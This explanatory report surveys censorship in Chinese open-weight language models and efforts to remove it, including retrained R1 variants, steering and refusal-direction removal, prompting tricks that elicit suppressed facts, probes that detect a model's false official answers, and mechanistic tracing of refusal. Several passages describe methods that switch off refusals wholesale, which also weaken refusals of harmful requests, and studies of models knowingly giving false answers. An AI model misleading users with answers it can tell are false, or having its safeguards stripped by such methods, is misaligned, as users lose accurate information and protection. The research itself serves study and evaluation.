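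Compression could also be the cause. The test took place before Perplexity fixed its API, so if xlr8harder used that API, the refusals may have come from the 8-bit version. When Rager and colleagues compared the two formats in English and Chinese, the 16-bit model refused no politically sensitive topics. Translation errors may also have contributed, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet translated the requests and xlr8harder could not check the Chinese.

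Perplexity used multilingual prompts for both training and testing, but published a single figure for all languages. A result of 0% means that no language in the test had a problem, but it doesn't show whether untested languages do.

### Microsoft's version

Microsoft released its own retrained R1, called MAI-DS-R1, in April 2025. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the company developed about 350,000 multilingual training examples on topics where users had reported bias in R1. It added 110,000 examples on safety and on requests a model should decline, taken from the public training data for Tülu 3. Together, the two sets are more than 11 times the size of Perplexity's dataset.

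The Azure version of Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* adds that R1 wrote the reasoning and answers for both sets of prompts. This is surprising, because R1 would normally censor many of the political ones. Microsoft does not explain its method, but it may have given R1 extra instructions or source material, or discarded the censored answers. Naseh and colleagues' comparison shows that R1 can write full answers on these subjects once it starts to reason, but any omissions in its answers would have gone directly into the new model's training data.

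Microsoft (2025) confirmed in a later data summary that it used AI-generated data. The summary also states that the training data contains no text, which must be a mistake, since the 460,000 examples are listed there too.

Microsoft tested MAI-DS-R1 on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, on topics that R1 blocks. Microsoft wrote in its summary that the model "blocked 99.3% of samples", but the figure is the share of blocked prompts that the new model answers, so Microsoft evidently meant "unblocked". About 23 prompts went unanswered. R1-1776 did equally well on this measure, but MAI-DS-R1 scored higher on "satisfaction", a scale from 0 to 4 for how well an answer addresses the question. The scale measures relevance, not truth, so a fluent answer that repeats the official account could get a high score.

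The tests also contradict part of Perplexity's claim that the retraining did no harm to R1's reasoning. R1-1776 did markedly worse than the other models on a set of school mathematics problems in Chinese. Perplexity's English benchmarks could not have detected this, so its claim holds only for the languages and subjects it tested.

### Safety refusals

Training a model to answer political questions could also make it more willing to explain how to build a weapon. Perplexity's published results cover censorship, knowledge and reasoning, but apparently not harmful requests. Microsoft tested harmful requests using 320 prompts from HarmBench, a collection covering subjects such as cybercrime and chemical weapons. MAI-DS-R1 produced less harmful content than R1 or R1-1776, probably because its training included the 110,000 safety examples. Developers can evidently remove political refusals and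 strengthen others in the same training run.

Rager and colleagues found that the smaller R1-1776 still refused requests involving weapons, self-harm, fraud and human trafficking. But they tested the 8-bit version, and compression may have brought back safety refusals along with the political ones, so the 16-bit version would need its own test.

### Newer decensored models

Two companies published decensored Qwen models in October 2026. One of them, Interpretic's version of Qwen3.8-27B, gave censored answers to 4 of 113 sensitive questions in Chinese, compared with 98 for the original, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*. With only 113 questions, its true rate of censored answers to similar questions could be from about 1% to 9%. Interpretic cautions that a substantive answer is not necessarily correct. It calls its method a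 "targeted weight edit", which changes selected weights directly instead of training the model on new answers. It has not published a paper or the code.

Hirundo used further training to remove Qwen3-Coder's political behaviour. It also retested the security of the model's code, which had varied with the client named in the instructions. The three main security gaps between clients were no longer statistically significant, but in another comparison the retrained model still wrote less secure code for an American defence contractor than for a neutral client. Hirundo thinks the remaining effect depends on the type of organisation rather than the country.

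The makers of all four decensored models measured the results themselves:

| Decensored model | Test | Censored before | Censored after |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1776 | Over 1,000 multilingual prompts | About 85% | 0% |
| MAI-DS-R1 | 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, chosen because R1 blocks them | 100% | 0.7% |
| Interpretic's Qwen3.8-27B | 113 questions in Chinese | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Hirundo's Qwen3-Coder | 500 questions written by Hirundo | 46.6% | 4.0% |

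The rates cannot be compared because each company chose its own questions and definition of censorship. Outsiders have confirmed only the result for R1-1776, and only for refusals and template answers. As of 1 November 2026, nobody outside Interpretic and Hirundo appeared to have repeated their tests, and Alibaba's Qwen team had not responded to either.

Decensoring also has to start again with each new release. In May 2025, three months after R1-1776 came out, DeepSeek replaced R1 with an update called R1-0528. The project SpeechMap.ai put 50 sensitive questions to several DeepSeek models in Chinese, and the China Media Project reports that V3 answered 52% of them fully, the original R1 30% and R1-0528 2%. In English, the update was slightly more open than R1. A company that wanted the newer model's abilities in Chinese would have had to accept its censorship or repeat Perplexity's work.

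Microsoft's version did not last long as a hosted service either. OpenRouter is a marketplace for access to AI models, and its page *MAI DS R1* shows that no company had offered the model there since 12 December 2025. The model's weights remain available on Hugging Face.

### Whose norms replace the official line

Users objected on R1-1776's Hugging Face page to Perplexity's claim that the model is unbiased. In *Ethical issue(s)*, lzh7522 complained that the company had collected data only on topics censored in China and had produced a model biased towards another political view. LauOverload asked in the same thread why Perplexity had not released its data if it wanted to reduce bias, and proposed an open project with contributors from different cultures. In *Perplexity should open source the dataset used for fine-tuning*, deh40 wanted the dataset published so that the public could judge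 it. Another user replied that every provider filters its models and that all of them have some bias from their training data. The replies to lzh7522 are mostly mockery from other users, and none is identifiably from Perplexity.

R1's censorship was about China, so a project to remove it had to concentrate on China, which weakens the complaint about the choice of topics. Restoring a suppressed fact also differs from adding an opposing slant. For example, a model that reports that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 is not taking a Western position.

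However, many of the prompts probably had no purely factual answer. A reply about whether Taiwan should be independent has to give some arguments more space than others, and whoever wrote the 40,000 reference answers had to make such choices. Perplexity has not named the experts who chose the topics or the source of the answers. The request to publish the data is reasonable because outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether the answers present several views or only replace the Chinese government's view with the US government's.

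If Perplexity had an American model write its Chinese answers, it could have put back some of the slant it was trying to remove. American models also lean towards Beijing when they answer in Chinese, and Fortune reports that models from four American companies were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise governments that restrict political speech.

Naseh and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tried to measure bias. They used answers from OpenAI's o3-mini-high as a relatively unbiased reference and had GPT-4.1 judge which model's answers were closer to them. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1, which was again made to reason first, in 69.8% of cases. The researchers suggest that R1-1776 may therefore still be biased. But the result only measures similarity to one OpenAI model as judged by another. R1-1776's answers could have been chosen less often because they were slanted,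 contained more factual errors, or were franker than o3-mini-high's.

Matched questions about different countries would be a better test, and CTGT's 152 published pairs could be a start. Researchers would ask them of R1, R1-1776 and a few models from other countries. If R1-1776 is as frank about the Great Leap Forward as about the Soviet famine in Ukraine, it has lost R1's special treatment of China. If it is consistently harsher on China than on other governments with a similar record, the retraining has overcorrected. The questions should also include American subjects, such as the wartime internment of Japanese Americans, since an American company chose the new answers.

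Microsoft claims less for its model, MAI-DS-R1, than Perplexity does for its own. It warns that the model may retain biases from R1 and from its training data, and may still invent facts.

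## Where the censorship sits inside the model

Perplexity's retraining got R1 to answer questions it had avoided, but the new training data contained the answers, so the result doesn't show how much of that information R1 already had. To find out how deep the censorship goes, researchers have to get a model to produce facts they haven't supplied.

### Three meanings of "deep"

Deep censorship can mean that the facts are missing from the model's weights, perhaps because the developer filtered them out of the pretraining text. It can also mean that the facts are in the weights but suppressed, so they rarely appear in the model's answers. Or it can mean that the model treats the official version as true and relies on it whenever the subject comes up. Lin's description of post-training as adding "avoidance patterns" fits suppression best.

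Suppose a model denies that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989. The denial looks the same in all three cases, but other tests should give different results:

| Test | Facts missing | Facts suppressed | Official version treated as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in an unfamiliar format | Vague or invented details | Correct, specific details | The official version again |
| Have the model check its denial for errors | It guesses | It marks the denial false | It marks the denial true |
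| Train it on unrelated material | Little change | Some facts reappear | Little change |

One model can combine all three. It might withhold what it knows about the killings, lack the name of a particular victim and treat the official account of Tibet's history as true. A developer has to supply missing facts, but may only need to change the model's behaviour to get it to state facts it already knows.

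### Ninety questions with known answers

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) ran versions of all three tests on Qwen3-32B and on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a smaller model that also processes images. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Liu Xiaobo, Covid-19 and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, then tuned their methods on 10 and tested them on the other 90.

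The reference facts come from GPT-4.1-mini, which answered each question 20 times. A fact went on the list if it appeared in at least three of those answers and passed a check by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The list has more than 1,500 facts. For a question about the symbols people in China use to remember Tiananmen, it includes candles and the Goddess of Democracy, a statue that protesters built in the square.

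The Qwen models answered every question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash scored each answer's honesty from 0 to 100, based on accuracy and completeness, and recorded which facts the answer mentioned or contradicted. The average answer from Qwen3-32B mentioned 45% of the facts, and 37% of its answers contradicted at least one. For 69% of the facts, its ten answers stated the fact correctly more often than they contradicted it. Most of the facts are therefore in its weights. The smaller model's figure was only 27%, so its weights could be missing many of them.

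These rates don't show how often Qwen3 gives false answers about China in general. The selection favoured falsehoods over refusals, because a refusal scored 50 out of 100 for accuracy and a false answer scored 0. That selection suits a study of what a model knows, since a model that always refuses gives researchers little to compare.

### What made the models more honest

Three methods worked best. In the first, the model continued an unfinished document instead of answering in a chat. The document showed a Chinese AI giving the official answer, followed by the start of a reply from an "Unbiased AI". In the second, the real question followed 16 questions about common misconceptions, each paired with an accurate answer the model had written earlier. The third was fine-tuning on examples of an assistant being honest about unrelated subjects, for example by admitting that its previous answer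 had been deceptive.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: honesty score | Qwen3-32B: answers with a false claim | Qwen3-VL-8B: honesty score | Qwen3-VL-8B: answers with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 37% | 17 | 45% |
| Unfinished document | 63 | 17% | 35 | 29% |
| 16 earlier answers | 66 | 21% | 26 | 48% |
| Honesty training | 52 | 33% | 40 | 37% |

None of the methods used material about the censored subjects, so the additional facts must have come from the models' own weights. After honesty training, the smaller model gave 73% of the facts correctly over ten attempts, up from 27%, which means that much of the knowledge it had seemed to lack was suppressed.

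The first two methods also worked on much larger models. The honesty score of R1-0528, DeepSeek's update of R1, rose from 15 to 83 with the unfinished document. With 16 earlier answers, the model stated 92% of the facts correctly over ten attempts, up from 26%. This is strong evidence of suppression in a model that had fully answered almost none of SpeechMap.ai's sensitive questions in Chinese.

The methods may work by disrupting a habit rather than by making the model more honest. Filling the conversation with ordinary exchanges also helped, even when they were unrelated to truthfulness. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard collection of chat examples, helped too. But honesty fell when the researchers replaced Alpaca's answers with answers from a DeepSeek model. The choice of teacher evidently matters even when the student is already censored.

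No method removed every falsehood. At best, 17% of Qwen3-32B's answers still contradicted a reference fact, compared with 4% of GPT-4.1-mini's. That comparison favors GPT-4.1-mini, because it supplied the facts. After honesty training, the smaller model still contradicted 20% of the facts more often than it stated them correctly, and never mentioned another 7%. Some of that 7% may be missing from its weights. Researchers could test how much censorship contributes by asking an uncensored model of the same size, which would probably lack some of the same facts.

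### Can a model recognise its own false answers?

A model that treats the official version as true should accept an official answer when asked to check the facts. Casademunt and colleagues tested this by showing each Qwen model its own earlier answers as if another model had written them. They left out answers that were hard to classify as truthful or untruthful. The figures below average the success rates on truthful and untruthful answers, so guessing would score 50%.

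| Method of detection | Qwen3-32B's answers | Qwen3-VL-8B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini checks the answer | 92% | 96% |
| The model checks it as another model's answer | 86% | 83% |
| The model is asked whether its last answer was inaccurate or biased | 75% | 34% |
| Probe | 71% | 83% |

Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of its own untruthful answers and the smaller model flagged about 95%, so neither consistently treats the official version as true, at least when fact-checking. The answers they failed to flag are weaker evidence that they do treat it as true, because GPT-4.1-mini also missed about 10% of Qwen3-32B's untruthful answers.

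The smaller model did much worse when the researchers asked it directly about its last answer. It flagged a problem in 21% of its untruthful answers and 52% of its truthful ones. The wording may have contributed, since the question used the phrase "factually inaccurate or biased statements" and Chinese officials often call critical accounts biased. The model may also have learned to defend official answers when responding as itself. Developers who use a Chinese model to check their own training data should therefore not rely on a follow-up question in the same conversation.

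A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. The researchers trained theirs on 306 pairs in which the same statement, such as that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal, followed an instruction to be accurate in one case and inaccurate in the other. The probe learned the difference in activity between the two instructions, and the researchers then applied it to the answers about China. For Qwen3-32B, it flagged 86% of the untruthful answers but also 43% of the truthful ones, which would be too many false alarms for most uses. For the smaller model, it flagged 69% of the untruthful answers and only 3% of the truthful ones.

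A probe trained on facts about whales and similar subjects works to some extent on Tiananmen, which suggests that a false official answer has something in common with a deliberate falsehood inside the model. This differs from a person privately knowing the truth, because the pretraining text contains both Chinese and foreign accounts, and a model can learn to write either and to recognise which one a fact-checker would accept. A harder test would require the model to use the fact without being asked about it. Researchers could request a world table of protests in which soldiers killed civilians and check whether it includes Beijing in 1989.

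### Finding a direction

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity and observe how its answers change. As a model processes text, each layer passes the next a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long. Researchers average these numbers over prompts the model censors, do the same for ordinary prompts, and subtract one average from the other. The result, called a direction, describes how the activity differs between the two kinds of prompt.

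Suppose the list had only two numbers, averaging (3, 5) on censored prompts and (1, 5) on ordinary ones. The direction is the difference, (2, 0). Adding it to the activity on an ordinary prompt makes that activity more like the activity on a censored prompt, and subtracting it from the activity on a censored prompt does the opposite. If the model then refuses the ordinary prompts and answers the censored ones, the direction affects refusal and isn't just correlated with it.

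Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, found such directions for refusal in eight models from American and Chinese companies. They could make refusals more or less frequent by adding or subtracting different amounts of a direction. This works on both political refusals and refusals to help with crime.

Three of the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 left their reasoning blank on 60% to 75% of 1,455 politically sensitive prompts, compared with at most 3% of harmless prompts. They refused 25% to 44% of the sensitive prompts, nearly always without reasoning.

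These rates are far above the 0.3% or less that Naseh and colleagues measured in the same models. The two studies used different prompts, and one of Cyberey and Evans's two collections consisted of questions an earlier Qwen model had refused. How the replies began may matter more. DeepSeek recommends starting each reply in a way that forces the model to reason, but Cyberey and Evans let the model choose whether to reason. If Naseh and colleagues followed the recommendation, both results could be right, because forcing R1 itself to reason removed about 98% of its censorship.

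In that case, R1's students inherited much more censorship than their low rates suggest. The Qwen2.5 models they started from did not write separate reasoning, so the tendency to leave it blank must have come from DeepSeek's training samples. This would weaken the argument that R1 learned most of its censorship in its final round of reinforcement learning, which relies on the students' low rates. Running both sets of prompts in both formats would be an easy way to settle this.

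### Refusals and template answers

In about 44% of its replies to sensitive prompts, the 7-billion-parameter student skipped its reasoning but still gave an answer without a refusal phrase. Cyberey and Evans report that these answers often followed the government's position. They found a separate direction for this "thought suppression" by comparing prompts on which the model skipped its reasoning with prompts on which it didn't.

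Subtracting this direction changed template answers as well as refusals. The model had refused to explain why the Tiananmen Square incident is taboo, but now gave reasons including political suppression and government censorship. On Taiwan, it described a complicated dispute instead of repeating the official statement. Subtracting the direction more strongly made it call Taiwan an independent nation.

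The Tiananmen answer is good evidence of suppressed knowledge, because the researchers added no text about the subject. The last answer on Taiwan is harder to interpret, because Taiwan's status is partly a matter of political judgement and pushing the model hard enough away from one slant may produce the opposite one. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often accurate answers replace template ones.

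In *Refusal Steering*, Garcia-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) switched off only political refusals in Chinese models, without retraining them. They point out that the models then answer from their original training data and alignment. They found many of the answers well balanced, but the method does not correct a model whose training favours the official line.

Casademunt and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-VL-8B from which other developers had removed a refusal direction. Those developers had derived the direction from harmful requests, not political questions, and lightly fine-tuned the model after the edit. Refusals on the 90 questions fell from 18% to less than 1%. But over ten attempts, the edited model still contradicted 38% of the facts more often than it stated them correctly, compared with 44% for the original model. Refusals and official falsehoods therefore seem to have at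 least partly separate causes inside the model.

### Recognising a topic and responding to it

A censored model has to recognise a sensitive question before it can treat that question differently. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes on nine open models to distinguish 24 prompts that are sensitive in China from 24 matched prompts that are not. The probes were right every time, but so were probes that separated food from technology and probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. With only 48 prompts and thousands of numbers describing each one, a probe can find a pattern that separates any two groups.

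A better test trains the probe on five sensitive subjects and tries it on a sixth. Average accuracy ranged from 94% to 100% across eight models, which suggests that they represent political sensitivity as something more general than a list of topics. One of the eight was Phi-4-mini, an American model from Microsoft, so recognising that a question is sensitive is not a sign of censorship.

Frank then used the political direction to alter four models. Frank concludes that in three of them, GLM-4-9B, Phi-4-mini and a model distilled from R1, this removed the censorship and produced accurate answers. The evidence for the claim about accuracy is only modest. Of 32 answers from the three models, 15 were accurate before the change and 17 after it, and evasive answers fell from six to four. Differences this small can easily be chance. The evidence on refusals is stronger, because they disappeared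 in every model, while altering unrelated directions such as formality had little effect.

With the political direction removed, Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but gave false answers. Of 96 responses, 39% described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor when the question was about Tiananmen, and 20% gave the wrong date. According to Frank, the political direction in this model also carries facts about the event, so removing it damages those facts.

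Another possible explanation is the size of the change. Frank reversed the direction in Qwen3-8B rather than just removing it, leaving it 1 to 19 times as strong as before in the opposite sense. The comparison prompts were about subjects that are not sensitive in China, so reversing the direction could have pushed the model towards foreign events. On either explanation, a falling refusal rate is a poor measure of whether an edit to a model's activity or weights has succeeded. Interpretic's edited Qwen model needs checking for wrong names and dates as well as censorship.

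A direction found in one model may also be useless in another. Qwen3-8B's political direction was almost unrelated to GLM-4-9B's, and applying it to GLM-4-9B did not reduce refusals beyond chance. Developers who edit models this way therefore have to find a new direction for each model.

### Where the redirection happens

A later study, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), traced the steps from recognition to refusal in Qwen3-8B. The signal that a prompt is politically sensitive forms in layers 15 and 16, a little before the middle of the network. In layer 17, one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) responds to the sensitive words. Other heads, mainly in layers 22 and 23, then strengthen the signal, pushing the model towards a refusal.

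Frank identified the head in layer 17 by swapping its activity between 120 sensitive prompts and matched ordinary ones. Replacing the head's activity on a sensitive prompt with its activity on the ordinary one made the model's response slightly more ordinary. The reverse swap made the response to the ordinary prompt slightly more like a censored one. The head had the strongest combined effect of the ten Frank tested this way. Switching it off also weakened the contributions of five of six later heads.

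The two swaps had a real but tiny effect, closing only about 1.1% and 0.3% of the gap between the sensitive and ordinary prompts. The swap test covered fewer than half of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 attention heads. The model's feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, supplied about 23% of the measured push towards refusal. The head in layer 17 is better described as an early step in a longer process than as a switch that controls the censorship.

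Tests of whole answers support this. Phi-4-mini has a similar head, but switching it off left the model refusing all 30 test prompts. Altering 26 heads across several layers reduced the refusals to 18. These results show how widely refusal can spread through a network, but they come from a model made outside China and don't measure how much political censorship an edit would remove from Qwen.

Qwen3-8B recognises the subject before later parts of the model redirect the response, which is consistent with suppression. But Frank calls the findings on answers other than refusals exploratory, and those answers now matter more. In the earlier study, Qwen3-8B refused four of 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese, while the newer Qwen3.5-9B refused none. Instead, Qwen3.5-9B's answers received the maximum score for following the Communist Party's account. The exact scores are unreliable because a Gemini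 model assigned them, and in a related check a human rater agreed with only 14 of the 43 answers it labelled evasive. Still, knowing how Qwen3-8B refuses may be of little help in understanding how its successor answers.

### Censorship in base models

The researcher who trained a Llama model on Qwen3.5-9B's answers also found that Qwen3.5's base model was already censored, which suggests that censorship can begin before post-training.

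The Qwen base model also identified itself as Qwen more often than other base models did. The researcher suspects that text from finished Qwen assistants entered its later pretraining. If so, the base model learned from censored answers before official post-training began, much as a student model learns from a teacher model. State media in the pretraining text could also have contributed, as could the filtering of forbidden material, which Chinese standards require. These three causes would leave different traces. Assistant transcripts should produce R1-style template answers and refusals, while filtering alone should leave gaps in the model's knowledge.

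Other Chinese base models may be much less censored. R1-Zero, for example, came from DeepSeek's base model and gave almost no official guidance.

A developer who chooses base weights to avoid censorship therefore has to test that specific model. A base model hasn't yet learned to answer questions, so asking it directly is not enough. A fairer method is to fine-tune the Chinese base model and one from outside China on the same few hundred human-written answers about everyday subjects, then ask both the 90 questions and a matching set about other countries. If the Chinese model denies more facts about China than the other model does, but not more about other countries, the difference probably comes from its base weights.

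The remedy is less certain than the test. Adding 660 honest answers about China nearly eliminated the denials in the Llama student, but that model had little censorship before it learned from Qwen, so a Qwen base model might need more. Retraining worked on R1, which was heavily censored, but R1's exact refusal returned in a compressed copy of the smaller R1-1776. The developer should therefore repeat the test on the finished model, at the numerical precision customers will use.

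Automated searches for hidden behaviour could help developers who have no list of sensitive subjects. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a reference model to match a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. They tried this on Qwen2.5 with 518 groups of prompts, two of which were relevant to its censorship. Their method scored 0.54 at ranking those two near the top, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random order scores 0.16.

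But the reference model has to be free of the behaviour. If a developer compares Qwen3.5's assistant with its base model, the search may miss any censorship the two share, because it will produce little difference between them. The method also works with a reference from another model family, so a base model from outside China would be safer.
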